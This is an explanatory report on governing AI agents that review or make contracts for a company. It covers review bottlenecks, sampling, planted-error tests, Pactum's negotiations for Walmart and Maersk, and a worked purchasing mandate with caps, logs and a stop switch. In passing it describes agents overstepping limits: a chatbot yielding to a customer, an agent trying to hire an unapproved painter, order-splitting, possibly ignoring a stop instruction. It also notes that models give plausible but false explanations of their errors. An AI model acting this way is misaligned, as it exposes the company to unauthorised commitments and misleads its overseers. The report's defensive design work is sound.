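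Removing 30% of the arrivals cuts the average time from ten days to about a third of a day, but only if the removed contracts take as long to review as the rest. A company is more likely to remove the easy ones. If those take 20 minutes each, the remaining contracts must average 60 minutes, and the lawyer can clear only eight a day. With 6.93 arriving each day, the average time is then 0.93 days, which is still far less than ten days but nearly three times the figure in the table.

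She can shorten the turnaround even more by reading faster. If she cuts each review from 48 minutes to 40, she can clear 12 contracts a day, and the average turnaround at 9.9 arrivals a day falls from ten days to about half a day. By the search formula, her catch rate drops from 80% to 74%. Everyone in the business will notice the faster service, but the extra missed errors may not surface for years. This pressure can lead even a diligent, rested lawyer to start approving contracts too quickly.

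Independent figures on how long contracts wait for legal approval are hard to find, and few departments at the Harvard workshop measured the time they saved against a baseline. As a rough guide, Multiverse used to take one to three days to return a confidentiality agreement that needed an hour's work. If those were eight-hour working days, each agreement spent between 88% and 96% of the time waiting, though part of that wait may have been on the customer's side.

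The furniture maker can measure this itself by recording when each contract arrives, when the lawyer starts on it and when she sends it back. If a contract spends two days in the department and she works on it for 48 minutes, a faster drafting tool will barely shorten the two days.

### A software company that outgrew its reviewers

Software companies have a similar problem, and they keep better records. A colleague usually reviews each change a programmer makes before it goes into the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a company whose head of technology told staff in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year. By April 2026 the average developer was submitting about twice as many changes as before. Total volume had grown to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers had grown to only 1.5 times.

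People reviewed 68% of changes, down from 89%, while the share reviewed by automated tools rose from about 19% to about 84%. The share with a human reviewer's comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month, but her approvals without comment roughly doubled. This looks like approval fatigue, though a reviewer may also read a change carefully and have nothing to add.

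Changes that still received a commented review continued to queue. Before the rise in volume, one in ten of these took more than about 63 hours from start to finish. That threshold peaked near 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. The company's overall times recovered mainly because more changes went through without a commented review.

The evidence on quality is more reassuring. Developers did not have to undo a larger share of changes, and AI-written changes did not lead to disproportionately more bug fixes. He et al. point out that these measures miss many defects. The study also covered only one company, which had generous AI budgets.

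A legal department should be careful about taking comfort from this. A programmer can often undo a bad change the same day, but a company needs the supplier's consent to get out of a bad contract. An indemnity can also go unnoticed for five years before anyone makes a claim.

### Fewer approvals and longer reading

The simplest remedy is to require prior approval for fewer contracts, using the review rule to choose which ones. If three of the lawyer's ten daily contracts are easy and take 20 minutes each, removing them frees an hour a day. She can spend that hour either reading the other seven more carefully or shortening the queue. If her manager fills it with new contracts, she can do neither.

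A time limit can protect that hour, depending on what happens when the limit expires. If an approval screen releases a contract after ten minutes without an answer, the contract goes out whether the reviewer found nothing wrong or never opened the file. When time runs out, the contract should stay blocked or go to a colleague, which increases the delay but makes it visible.

A minimum reading time is easy to get around, since a reviewer can open the contract and do something else until the time is up. Limiting how many contracts one person may approve in a day works better. If a proper review takes 48 minutes, a lawyer who approved 40 contracts yesterday did not review them all properly, because that would have taken 32 hours. The company should hire help or send her fewer contracts.

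### How large a sample to read

Sampling takes far less time than prior approval, but a small sample finds only common errors. Suppose the furniture maker's agent accepts 600 small contracts a month, and a lawyer reads 30 chosen at random. For the table, suppose also that she recognises every bad acceptance she reads.

| Bad acceptances among the 600 | Chance that a sample of 30 includes at least one | Sample needed for a 95% chance |
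|---|---|---|
| 30 | 79% | 56 |
| 12 | 46% | 132 |
| 3 | 14% | 379 |
| 1 | 5% | 570 |

If the lawyer reads 30 contracts, she will probably notice an agent that misreads one renewal clause in twenty. A sample of that size is almost useless for finding a single disastrous indemnity, so contracts that could contain one need prior approval. If she catches only 60% of the errors she reads, the sample in the second row must rise from 132 to about 220.

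If a review of 30 contracts finds no errors, the true error rate could still be almost 10%. To show that the rate is below 1%, the company needs to review about 300 contracts and find no errors.

The lawyer should also spread the sample over the month. Reading one or two contracts a day takes no longer in total than reading 30 on the last Friday, and she may find a repeated error while the company can still cancel or give notice. The sample must be random, because if she picks the contracts that look interesting, she may find more errors but cannot estimate the error rate from them.

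### A second AI system

A second AI system can check every contract for very little money. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI systems. The best caught 71 and the worst caught 30, but together they caught 93. Adding systems can therefore catch many more errors, at least in scientific papers.

The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions, made by Litvak deleting information from a paper. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* found a similar weakness in AI systems that check clinical notes, and five kinds of remedy, including changes to the prompt and repeated votes, did not fix it. In the experiment that paper cites, physicians caught omissions about as often as other errors, although they missed most of both. A company that relies on a second AI to notice a missing liability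 cap may therefore be using it for the task it does worst.

AI systems also tend to notice the same things. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of reviews of scientific papers, found that two AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper 20.9% of the time, compared with 3.4% for two human reviewers and 5.1% for a human and an AI. Agreement between two AI systems is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between an AI and a person who has not seen its answer. Using a model from a different vendor may help, but the six models in the earlier missing-clause test shared errors, which suggests that changing vendors will not make the mistakes independent.

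The main cost of a second system is likely to be its false alarms, which Litvak did not measure. On the furniture maker's own confidentiality template, serious errors cost an average of $10 per agreement. If a second system catches 30% of them and a lawyer confirms each one, it saves $3 per agreement. If it also flags 2% of sound agreements, and each flag costs $80 to review, the false alarms cost about $1.60 per agreement and the check is worth running. If it flags 5%, they cost about $4, and the company would do better without it. If there are too many false alarms, the lawyer will also learn to dismiss correct flags.

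### Testing the reviewers

A company can measure what share of errors its reviewers catch by planting some. A senior lawyer takes copies of real contracts, changes a liability cap in one and deletes a termination right from another, then adds them to the normal review queue. She removes them before they can go to the other side. Staff should know that the company runs such tests, but not which contracts are part of them.

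Planting 20 errors gives only a rough estimate of the share that reviewers catch. If they catch 12, their true catch rate could plausibly be from 36% to 81%. If they catch 60 out of 100, the range narrows to 50% to 70%. A small team would need months to collect results on 100 planted errors, and should probably measure its combined rate before judging individuals.

Planted errors can also overstate how well reviewers catch real ones. A cap of $10 in a million-dollar contract is easier to find than the ambiguous wording a good opponent would draft, and reviewers who see a planted error every morning will stay more alert than they would if real ones appeared twice a year. The best errors to plant are ones the system has actually made, including clauses it failed to mention.

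The test can separate automation bias from ordinary difficulty if some reviewers see the system's wrong recommendation and others see only the contract. If those who see only the contract miss 30% of the errors and those who also see "acceptable" miss 55%, the recommendation accounts for the extra 25 percentage points. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) notes that establishing a psychological bias usually takes several data points rather than a single decision. One bad approval is therefore weak evidence that a lawyer trusts the system too much, but a year of test results could justify changing the review screen.

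### Whether junior lawyers still learn

Removing routine review may also remove the work junior lawyers learn from. A trainee who has read 300 confidentiality agreements recognises a strange clause immediately. If an AI agent handles all these agreements, in ten years the company may have nobody who can review the difficult contracts it still sends to a person. All eight discussion groups at the Harvard workshop worried about lawyers losing skills. Rosenthal warns that juniors who use AI for their first analysis may reach the right answer without learning how to get there.

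The best evidence so far is more encouraging than these fears suggest. University of Minnesota Law School's *Research Insights* describes a randomised trial that four of the university's professors ran with about 100 upper-level law students. One group used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from the start, and the other used AI only as a final editor, according to the blog Midwest Frontier AI. In the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, one of the professors explains that the students who used AI early did better on later work, even after the researchers took it away. However, completing a sequence of legal tasks in a trial is very different from spending five years in a department where an agent handles the easy contracts.

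Routine review is also poorer training than the objection implies. A junior who approves 120 agreements a day mostly learns to approve them quickly, and she seldom finds out whether she was right. She would learn more from reading the monthly sample before she sees the system's answers, then comparing her notes with a senior lawyer's. Planting errors in the sample would make the exercise more useful, since most of the agreements will be fine and she needs practice at finding problems.

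Reviewing thirty agreements at 48 minutes each takes three working days a month. The company should count part of that time as training, since the sampling alone may not justify all of it. Reviewing confidentiality agreements will not teach her to negotiate an indemnity with a hotel chain, so she also needs to work on some of the full reviews, with a lawyer separately reading the same contract.

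## Writing and enforcing the limits on what a system may commit to

A lawyer who reads thirty of last month's acceptances can find a bad one only after the company has made it. Restricting what the system can agree to prevents many bad acceptances. Large companies have set such limits for several years when they let software negotiate with their smaller suppliers.

### Walmart and Pactum

Big companies usually negotiate only with their major suppliers, which typically account for a fifth of suppliers and four-fifths of spending, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Procurement in the Age of Automation*. The rest get a standard contract. Walmart's Canadian business tested whether a chatbot could negotiate with some of those remaining suppliers instead. Pactum, a Californian company, provided the chatbot. Its chief executive, Martin Rand, told Retail Dive that such deals range from about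 $100,000 to the low millions.

The original account is *How Walmart Automated Supplier Negotiations*, a November 2022 Harvard Business Review article co-written by a Walmart vice-president. Talking Logistics' *Negotiating With A Chatbot* (2023) quotes its main results. The three-month pilot covered things that Walmart uses but does not sell, such as carts and fleet services. The chatbot reached agreement with 64% of the suppliers, against a target of 20%, in an average of 11 days. Walmart saved an average of 1.5% and extended its payment terms to an average of 35 days. Talking Logistics gives the number of suppliers as 89 in one passage and 100 in another, so the 64% could mean 57 suppliers or 64.

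Before the chatbot contacts anyone, the buyer's staff decide what it may trade. MIT Sloan Management Review gives three examples: a lower price in return for earlier payment, 60 days' written notice of termination in place of a right to end the contract at will, and a chance for the supplier to sell more. Pactum also asks each client for red lines that the software must not cross, according to Kahn (2021) in *This A.I. startup is saving Walmart and other big companies millions*. According to an IEEE Spectrum extract on the website Human Progress, the language models gather information but don't write new clauses, and the chatbot then offers the supplier perhaps three sets of terms.

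A supplier therefore has little chance of talking the chatbot into an unusual indemnity. But the chatbot could still choose a permitted option based on wrong data, or staff could have permitted a bad option, so MIT Sloan Management Review's claim that such tools eliminate surprise results seems too strong.

Later figures are mostly better, but many come from the vendor. Talking Logistics quotes a later agreement rate of 68%, and ASCM, a trade association for supply-chain managers, reports that Walmart extended the pilot to the United States, Chile and South Africa. Rand told Kahn in 2021 that clients like Walmart gained 2.8% to 6.8% in profitability on each deal. Fox Business' *Walmart using AI to negotiate cost, purchase terms with vendors* reports that in 2023 Pactum put Walmart's average savings at 3% and said the software had negotiated with 2,000 suppliers at once. MIT Sloan Management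 Review gives 7% to 10% without naming a source. Pactum's *Enterprise procurement, already autonomous* claims typical cost reductions of 1% to 7% across all the company's clients, and says that 82% of suppliers in one Walmart campaign preferred the software to a human negotiator.

A high agreement rate proves little, because a chatbot that conceded everything would reach agreement with nearly everybody. The savings are better evidence, but none of these figures shows how many of the deals Walmart would have refused if a buyer had read them. The savings also have to be weighed against the vendor's fees. According to Kahn, Pactum charged $120,000 a year in 2021, plus either a share of the client's gains or $600 to $6,500 for each successful negotiation. A saving of 1.5% on a $100,000 deal is $1,500, which could be less than the fee for that negotiation alone. A vendor paid for each agreement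 also has an incentive to reach more of them, so the client should set the red lines itself.

### Why a person approves the deal at Maersk

Maersk, the Danish shipping company, has also used Pactum's software. Revilla and Saenz (2025) report in *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations* that a human expert at Maersk approves the final agreement, while Walmart lets AI settle restocking terms for cheap, frequently bought goods without human approval. MIT Sloan Management Review had described the buyer as stepping out of the process once the chatbot was running, and made no exception for Maersk. Maersk may have added the approval later, or may require it only for some deals.

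Neither account gives Maersk's reasons, but the trucking it buys suggests one. Rand told FreightWaves, in *Pactum using AI to revolutionize shipping contract negotiations*, that the software agrees rates with local truckers a couple of weeks before a ship reaches port, because volatile energy prices had made annual contracts hard to sustain. A maximum price that was sensible in May may be far too generous in June. The expert who reviews the final rate knows things about the current market that the limits may not reflect. She can also check one price for one route in a minute or two, so the review is worthwhile even if the limits are seldom wrong.

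Restocking terms for cheap goods change more slowly, and a small concession on one costs little. Requiring a person to approve each of 2,000 simultaneous negotiations would also remove much of the benefit.

Maersk's venture arm invested in Pactum in 2022 (Pulley, 2022, *Can AI Negotiate The Best Freight Rates?*), so distrust of the vendor is a less likely explanation for Maersk's caution. The investment is also a reason to discount Maersk's praise for the product. Walmart was also undecided in 2025, when it said in a statement that it was still evaluating which actions suited autonomous agents and which needed human approval.

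If this explanation is right, the furniture maker can let an agent buy varnish within a fixed price limit for months. The price of oak changes more, so buying it requires either a limit that follows the market or a person who checks the price.

### A mandate for the purchasing agent

The furniture maker's mandate for its purchasing agent could fit on one page. All the figures are invented.

| Clause | Limit | How the company enforces it |
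|---|---|---|
| Permitted acts | Order timber, varnish and fittings on the company's own purchase terms; agree price, quantity and delivery date | The order form has no other fields |
| Counterparties | The 40 suppliers on the approved list | The ordering system rejects any other supplier number |
| Value per deal | $10,000, including tax and delivery | A separate program calculates the value |
| Total exposure | $30,000 a day, of which $15,000 with any one supplier; $60,000 in orders that no person has looked at | The same program keeps running totals |
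| Duration | Delivery within 60 days; no renewals or minimum purchases | The order form rejects later dates |
| Forbidden terms | Exclusivity, uncapped liability, transfer of intellectual property, settlement of claims, admissions | The agent can send only approved text |
| Escalation | Any order outside these limits; a price 15% above the last one paid; a supplier's own terms; new bank details; any mention of a dispute | The order stays blocked until a buyer decides |
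| Expiry | Three months after approval, or at once if the model or the purchase terms change | The agent's login stops working |

The mandate starts with permitted acts because nobody can list everything an agent should not do. Thoughtworks, a consultancy that sells help with such limits, describes an experiment from April 2026 in which a company called Andon Labs gave an AI agent a shop lease in San Francisco, $100,000 and an instruction to make a profit. The agent tried to hire a painter in Afghanistan because of a mistake with a vendor form. A list of approved tradespeople would have excluded this painter, while a list of forbidden acts probably would not have covered the case.

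The duration clause covers obligations that a value limit can miss. A two-year contract for fittings at $900 a month comes to $21,600. The company should count the whole amount, as Willamette University does for its human signatories, and should not let the agent agree to anything that renews automatically.

Each forbidden term can cost far more than the order it appears in. A supplier might offer 5% off a $6,000 order if the furniture maker buys all its oak there for two years. The agent would save $300, but the company could not buy elsewhere even if that supplier raised its prices. A handle maker's standard terms might give it ownership of designs the furniture maker drew. Another supplier might offer a $200 credit for warped boards "in full settlement". An agent that treats this as a discount could give up a $3,000 claim for spoiled table tops. An agent that apologises for paying late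 may also admit a debt the company disputes.

The escalation triggers are mostly events that ordinary software can recognise, such as a changed bank account or a price above a set level. An instruction to "escalate anything unusual" would leave the agent to decide what is unusual, and it may miss cases where it has misunderstood something. Mentions of a dispute are harder to detect, so the company should search for a broad list of words and accept some false alarms.

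An expiry date forces someone to review the mandate. Without one, the agent could still be buying under limits that were set for a model two versions old, based on last year's prices and approved by a manager who has left. Three months is short enough to catch most of these changes and long enough that people don't start renewing the mandate without reading it.

### Why a cap on each deal is not enough

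A person who keeps placing $6,000 orders will get tired or notice that the warehouse is full, but an agent may do neither. Suppose the company's stock record fails at 6 p.m. on a Friday and shows no timber. The agent then orders $6,000 worth every ten minutes, from one supplier after another, until a buyer arrives at 8 a.m. on Monday.

| Limits in force | Orders by Monday | Total committed |
|---|---|---|
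| $10,000 per order | 372 | $2,232,000 |
| The same, plus $30,000 a day | 20 | $120,000 |
| The same, plus $60,000 in orders that no person has looked at | 10 | $60,000 |

Each of the 372 orders is within the per-deal cap, but together they add up to more than half the value of a company worth $4 million. Lowering the cap would be a poor remedy, because at $1,000 an order the agent could still commit the company to $372,000 over the weekend, and on ordinary days it could hardly buy anything.

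The daily cap limits the damage, but it resets at midnight, so the agent can place five orders on each of the four days. The $60,000 limit resets only after a buyer has looked at the orders. She need not study each one, because a glance at a list of ten identical timber orders would show that something had gone wrong.

A supplier, or the agent itself, might also split a large purchase into smaller ones. An order for $40,000 of oak could become four orders of $10,000 each. A daily limit of $15,000 per supplier would let only one of them through on the first day, which gives a buyer time to notice the others.

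The company must count offers as well as completed orders towards the daily total. Suppose the agent offers to buy $9,000 worth of timber from each of twelve suppliers, hoping that one will accept. If only completed orders counted, every offer would pass the check, and the company would have agreed to spend $108,000 if all twelve suppliers accepted that afternoon. The program should therefore set aside $9,000 when each offer goes out and release it if the supplier refuses or the offer lapses. Under a $30,000 cap, the agent could have only three such offers open at once. It could contact more suppliers by asking for quotes, which do not commit the company to buy.

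The daily cap involves the same trade-off as other reviews. If the company's busiest day last year came to $24,000, a cap of $30,000 should rarely interfere. A cap of $12,000 might stop the agent every week, and someone would soon raise it to $100,000 to end the complaints.

### Instructions and built-in limits

It is worth copying the mandate into the agent's instructions, because an agent given its limits will waste less time on deals it cannot complete. But a model may overlook an instruction in a long document, misinterpret it, or give in to a persistent customer, as the British shop's chatbot apparently did.

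In *AI exhibits human-like bargaining behaviour* (Kirshner, Pan and colleagues, 2026), AI systems played suppliers and retailers negotiating prices and quantities. The systems bargained much as people do but were more willing to close a deal. An agent with that tendency needs a maximum price that it cannot exceed, even to reach an agreement.

A built-in limit does not depend on the model's cooperation. The furniture maker could set up its ordering system as follows.

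1. The agent fills in a draft order with the supplier, item, quantity, price and delivery date.
2. A separate program, which contains no AI, compares the draft with the mandate and the running totals.
3. If the order is within the limits, the program sends it. The agent has no login or signing certificate with which to send an order itself.
4. If the order is outside the limits, the program blocks it and alerts a buyer.

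A supplier who persuades the agent to spend $40,000 then gets nothing, because the agent can only produce a draft.

The program must work out an order's value itself, and should take the price and pack size from the supplier's price list. The agent that ordered $40,000 of oak had misread a pack size. If it read a pack of ten boards as a single board, it might have entered the order as $4,000, and a program that relied on that figure would have allowed the order.

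The same problem affects a clause that the law firm Vorys suggests for contracts with AI vendors. The vendor promises to set up the service so that the agent "cannot knowingly exceed" its authorisation or monetary limit. An agent that exceeds a limit because it misread a pack size has not done so knowingly, so the vendor could argue that it had kept its promise. The furniture maker should ask the vendor to delete "knowingly".

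The agent also needs its own identity. Stoel Rives' *Securing and Contracting Agentic AI* recommends that companies avoid shared credentials, use short-lived digital keys and give each agent only the permissions its task requires. If the agent logs in as the head of purchasing, it can do whatever she can, and the records will not show which of them placed an order.

Limits on payment don't always prevent a system from committing the company to a purchase. The company's bank can refuse to pay more than $10,000 at a time, but the refusal does not cancel a $40,000 contract. The company would still owe the money and would also be late in paying it. Payment limits are useful against fraud and for purchases that the buyer pays for at once. When goods arrive before the invoice, the company has to check the order before the system sends it.

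An agent with an ordinary email account can get round these limits. If it can write freely to suppliers, it can confirm 30 tonnes of oak in a friendly message that never passes through the ordering system. The company could let it send only fixed messages, such as a request for a quote or an acknowledgement, and have a person write the rest. This makes the agent less useful, but without the restriction it could agree to anything.

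Forbidden terms are the hardest limits to build in, because software adds up prices much more reliably than it interprets clauses. Thoughtworks recommends scanning drafts for forbidden clauses and blocking the negotiation when one appears, but the scanner also has to interpret language, so it can miss a clause just as the agent can. The furniture maker avoids most of this risk by letting the agent order only on the company's own terms, because a program can check that a text is unchanged without interpreting it. The supplier may still reply with different terms, so the system must send that reply to a buyer before anyone accepts the goods.

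### Telling suppliers about the limits

A built-in limit stops most orders above it, but the check itself may fail, and outsiders can often enforce an order despite a limit that they had no reason to know about. Telling suppliers about the limit reduces this risk. The furniture maker could put a notice like this in its framework agreements and on every order:

> An automated system placed this order. It can place orders of up to $10,000. A larger order takes effect only when our purchasing office confirms it in writing.

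The agreement matters more than the notice on the order, because it can settle in advance how both sides will treat an unconfirmed order. The agreement could also include the European Law Institute's draft terms on unexpected outcomes.

The agent's name and title also affect what suppliers may reasonably assume. Thoughtworks points out that outsiders will attribute more authority to an agent called "VP of Procurement" than to one called "Junior Clerk", even if both have the same technical limits. A company that gives its agent an impressive title to speed up negotiations may therefore be widening the agent's apparent authority, so a plain title such as "ordering assistant" is safer.

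The company should disclose the limits of the agent's authority but keep its bargaining position private. A supplier needs to know that the agent cannot order more than $10,000 worth of oak at once, but if it also knew that the company would pay up to 15% more than last time, it would ask for exactly that. Disclosing the $10,000 limit has a small drawback, since some suppliers may split their offers to fit under it. This is another reason to limit the daily total for each supplier.

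When the company replaces the agent or withdraws its mandate, it should tell the suppliers the same day. Otherwise, suppliers who have filled the agent's orders for a year may reasonably assume it is still authorised to place them.

### Signed records of what the company authorised

A notice works only if somebody reads it. If the supplier also uses an automated system, the company can send the limits as a digital record that the system checks before it accepts an order.

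The head of purchasing would create a short file stating which agent may place orders, for which goods, up to what value and until when. She would sign it with a private key, a secret number that only she controls. The supplier's system would use her matching public key to confirm that she signed the file and that nobody has altered it since. If someone had changed $10,000 to $50,000, the check would fail. The system would then compare the order with the file and reject anything above the limit.

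Payment companies and retailers are developing similar records for shoppers. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, calls them mandates. One type records the limits a shopper sets before an agent buys something on its own, and another records her approval of a particular basket at a particular price. These mandates are narrower than a company's mandate, which covers everything the agent may commit to.

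Walmart keeps the permission in the customer's account. According to The Indian Express' *Walmart launches tools for AI agents to shop for customers*, its "Agent Profiles" let customers authorise individual agents, set a spending limit or require approval for each purchase, view an agent's purchases separately and revoke its access at any time. Lebanon24 reports that Walmart compares this to adding an authorised user to a credit card, and that its returns policy still applies when an agent does something the customer did not intend. A small buyer may benefit more from a right to return unwanted goods than from a perfect record of what it authorised. The furniture maker could ask its regular suppliers for the same right, perhaps for seven days and in return for paying the carriage.

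A signed record helps the supplier as well as the company. If the agent orders $9,000 worth of the wrong varnish, the supplier can prove that the agent had authority to spend that much, though not that anyone at the company wanted the varnish. The record's signature still passes verification after the company withdraws the agent's authority, so the supplier's system must check a list of cancelled records, or the company must issue records that expire within days.

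### Logs and the stop switch

When the supplier delivers $40,000 of oak, the furniture maker will need to know what happened before it can decide whether to pay, argue mistake or blame its software vendor. Thoughtworks recommends logging every decision with the instructions, tools and data behind it. For this order, the furniture maker would want a record of the supplier's message, the agent's instructions, the model version, the draft order, the value the checking program calculated, the text sent and the name of anyone who approved it.

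The company should rely less on the agent's explanation of why it ordered so much oak, because a language model can produce a plausible reason afterwards that has little to do with what caused the error. The price list and the draft order would show the misread pack size. They would also let the company search for other orders with the same mistake, which may be more urgent than explaining this one.

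The vendor often holds these records. Mayer Brown's *Key Contract Issues in Agentic AI Implementation and Integration Deals* (2026) advises customers to secure access to logs, prompts and model versions, to agree how long the vendor keeps them, and to preserve these rights for a reasonable time after the contract ends. In England, an ordinary contract claim can be brought up to six years after the breach. A vendor that deletes its logs after 90 days could leave the furniture maker without evidence for almost all of that time, so the company should export a copy every month.

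A stop switch ends the agent's power to act. Thoughtworks suggests automatic pauses when the software returns many errors or the market becomes volatile. Mayer Brown advises the parties to identify who can suspend an agent, change its authority or restore an earlier version. For the purchasing agent, the quickest method is to cancel its access to the ordering program rather than tell it to stop, because it might not follow that instruction.

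After the company stops the agent, someone still has to handle its open offers and deadlines. Suppliers can still accept offers the agent has already sent, so the company must withdraw them, and a supplier who accepts before the withdrawal arrives may have a contract. If an agent also tracks the renewal date of the warehouse software, switching it off in the week when notice is due could cost the company another $120,000. The stop procedure therefore needs a list of open offers and coming deadlines, and a person to take them over.

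The company should test the switch on a quiet morning and time it. If finding the right person and cancelling the access takes 20 minutes, an agent making four transactions a minute, as in McCormack's example, could complete 80 more before it stops.

### The Agent Scope schedule

If a vendor built and runs the agent, the furniture maker can only partly enforce its mandate itself. Mayer Brown's *Contracting Opportunities And Challenges For Emerging Agentic AI Companies* (2026) proposes adding an "Agent Scope" or "Automation Authority" schedule to the contract between vendor and customer. The schedule would list the kinds of action the agent may perform, the systems it may access, the conditions under which it operates and the points at which a person must review or approve its work. It could also state how the customer's changes to the agent affect the vendor's promises.

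Mayer Brown wrote this advice for vendors, who want the schedule because a court might otherwise hold them responsible for whatever their agents foreseeably do. The firm's earlier *Contracting for Agentic AI Solutions* (2026) describes much the same document from the customer's side, using the terms "delegation of authority" and "policy guardrails". A customer can ask the vendor to warrant that the agent will materially comply with these limits, and to cover third-party claims if it does not. A vendor may be more willing to agree if the limits are clearer.

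The schedule should match the mandate. If the mandate allows orders of up to $10,000 and the schedule allows $25,000, an $18,000 order would break the company's rules without putting the vendor in breach. Accuracy targets need the same care. Mayer Brown gives the example of a vendor that promises to process 99% of invoices correctly. Applied to 600 orders a month, that target would allow six wrong orders, and the company would want to know how large they could be.

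Review points can work against the customer. Mayer Brown suggests that the vendor's duty to cover third-party claims might exclude any action that the agent escalated and the customer's reviewer approved. It also tells vendors that requiring human review of consequential decisions can limit their liability. If the furniture maker's schedule has twenty approval points, each one could shift responsibility to a buyer who has ten seconds to look at the screen. The company should agree only to reviews it has the staff to carry out properly.

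Even with a good schedule, the company may recover little money from the vendor. Suppose the vendor charges $24,000 a year and limits its liability to one year's fees. If its agent orders timber all weekend and the system enforces only a cap on each deal, the agent would commit the company to $2,232,000, of which the company could recover about 1%. If the system also enforced the mandate's other limits, the same failure would commit the company to $60,000, and the vendor's $24,000 would cover 40% of that.

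## Who sets the limits and answers for them

If a vendor repays only 1% of a loss, its customer bears the rest, so somebody at the furniture maker has to decide how much the purchasing agent may commit, and answer for the result. Many companies have not given anyone that job. When the Harvard Law School Center on the Legal Profession asked the 60 legal leaders at its June 2026 workshop who was responsible for measuring AI's impact, the most common answer was "no single owner". The survey is preliminary, and the software company Workday sponsored the event. But the respondents were senior and interested enough in the subject to attend, so other departments may well be further behind.

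### Owners, checkers and the board

The unit that benefits from a system should own it, so the head of purchasing should own the purchasing agent. She proposes its mandate, provides the buyers who handle escalations and explains any bad orders. If the technology team owned the agent, she would get the faster service while that team answered for its mistakes.

The technology team builds the limits, keeps the logs and tests the stop switch. It can confirm that the ordering program blocks orders above $10,000, but it has no reason to know whether $10,000 is the right limit. A risk team, or the head of finance in a smaller company, should run the sampling and check the owner's figures, because an owner who inspects her own system has a reason to find few errors.

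The chief executive makes sure every system has an owner and settles disagreements between departments. The board decides how much the company can afford to have at risk and makes sure it hears about problems. It should not approve individual mandates, because directors who meet six times a year can't keep up with limits that expire every three months. The board of a company worth $4 million might decide that no system may ever have more than $100,000 in commitments that no person has seen.

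Nobody should be able to give an agent more authority than they have themselves. Suppose the head of purchasing may approve contracts of up to $50,000, and the agent's mandate caps each order at $10,000 but allows a total of $60,000 in orders that nobody has reviewed. The total is the better measure of what she would be authorising, so someone more senior needs to approve the mandate.

The furniture maker could divide the decisions as follows.

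| Decision | Who makes it | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Propose a mandate | Head of purchasing | She names the buyers who will handle escalations |
| Approve a mandate | Head of finance for the money limits, head of legal for the legal terms | Both must agree, or the chief executive decides and records why |
| Widen a mandate | The same two people | The head of purchasing supplies evidence from reviewed orders |
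| Exceed the board's ceiling | The board | No one else may do this, even for a day |
| Narrow a mandate | The head of purchasing, finance or legal, acting alone | She tells the other two the same day |
| Suspend the agent | Any of them, the technology manager or the buyer on duty | None |
| Restart the agent | Head of purchasing and technology manager together | They have found the cause |
| Approve one order outside the mandate | A buyer with enough signing authority of her own | The order counts as hers |

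The company deliberately makes suspending the agent much easier than widening its mandate. If buyers can place a day's orders by hand for an extra $600, and a faulty agent could lose the company $15,000 that day, suspending it is worthwhile whenever the chance of a fault is above 4%. A buyer who has to find two managers before she can suspend the agent will probably wait until a fault seems much more likely than that.

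### Recording the reason for a decision

Stacey Quaye, who leads the product legal team at the financial technology company Tipalti, describes three conditions for strong governance in *The modernisation of the in-house legal function* (Thomas, 2026), an International Bar Association article. The conditions are clear decision rights, defined rules for escalation and automatic record-keeping. They come from one practitioner's experience and are not a standard the association has adopted, but they are a sensible test. The table above would meet the first condition, and the triggers in the agent's mandate would meet the second.

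Automatic records are harder to get right than they sound, because the system may store an approval when the reasons for it were only spoken or typed into a chat. Quaye calls this a "shadow rationale". Suppose the head of finance raises the agent's daily cap from $30,000 to $40,000, and the agent overspends a month later. A log will record who changed the cap and when, but not whether she was preparing for two large hotel orders or was tired of complaints from purchasing. Quaye recommends recording the decision, the reason and the owner together, in a form simple enough that people will use it. One line would be enough here: "Daily cap $40,000 until 30 September, because two hotel orders fall in the same week; head of finance."

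She also warns that dashboards can provide "false comfort". If the company has set the wrong risk levels, an orderly workflow will apply them to every contract without anyone noticing. The record of reasons also helps here, because a later reader can see that the hotel orders have gone out and the higher cap no longer has a purpose.

### Should the general counsel approve mandates or only advise?

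Some companies would object to giving the head of legal any vote on mandates. She could instead advise the business and leave the decision to it, as she does when a buyer chooses warehouse software.

The argument for approval is that a mandate settles in advance thousands of decisions that nobody will look at individually, so a mistake in the mandate can repeat across all of them. Approval also takes little of a lawyer's time. If she spends six hours on the purchasing agent's mandate every three months, that is 24 hours a year. At 600 orders a month, it works out to 12 seconds an order, far less than reviewing each order would take.

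Approval also corrects an imbalance in incentives. The head of purchasing benefits from a wider mandate this month, but a bad indemnity may not lead to a claim for five years, by which time she may work somewhere else. Gartner (2026), a research and advisory company, says general counsel are ultimately accountable for legal risk events involving AI. It seems unfair to hold them accountable for risks they had no power to refuse.

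But a lawyer has no special knowledge of how much oak a factory needs. If she must approve the whole mandate, she either defers to the purchasing department on spending or overrules people who know more about it. She also has a reason to be too strict, because her colleagues will remember a bad contract she allowed but seldom notice the good ones she prevented. If approvals take three weeks, some teams will start using agents without telling her.

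The head of legal's approval may also weaken everyone else's sense of responsibility. Thomas describes how a business can believe the legal team approved a decision because a tool cleared it, while the lawyers believe they only followed the system. A signature from the head of legal gives the business an even better excuse. After an incident, she would also be in the awkward position of investigating a mandate she had approved. American courts generally protect the confidentiality of legal advice but not of business decisions, so the more she acts as a manager, the harder it may be to keep her communications about the mandate out of a lawsuit.

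A purely advisory role has more influence than it appears to. Few managers would ignore a written warning that a mandate exposes the company to uncapped liability, because if something went wrong, the document would show that they had been warned. But if a manager does ignore the warning, the agent can still start work, which it could not do if approval were required.

Gartner advises that if another function already leads AI governance effectively, legal should keep to its traditional oversight role, with "clear go/no-go criteria" that tell the business when a project needs legal review. If no function leads it, the general counsel should establish the framework and assign decision rights, but need not own AI governance permanently. This advice is sensible for governance as a whole, but it does not cover who should sign a particular mandate.

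The furniture maker's split answers most of the objections on both sides. The head of legal approves the permitted acts, the forbidden terms, the contract text and the triggers for disputes, all of which involve legal judgement. She only advises on the money limits. If she doesn't reply within five working days, the mandate goes to the chief executive and stays inactive until he decides. This protects the business from a slow lawyer without treating her silence as consent. The chief executive can overrule her, but he has to write down why, and she can take the matter to the board.

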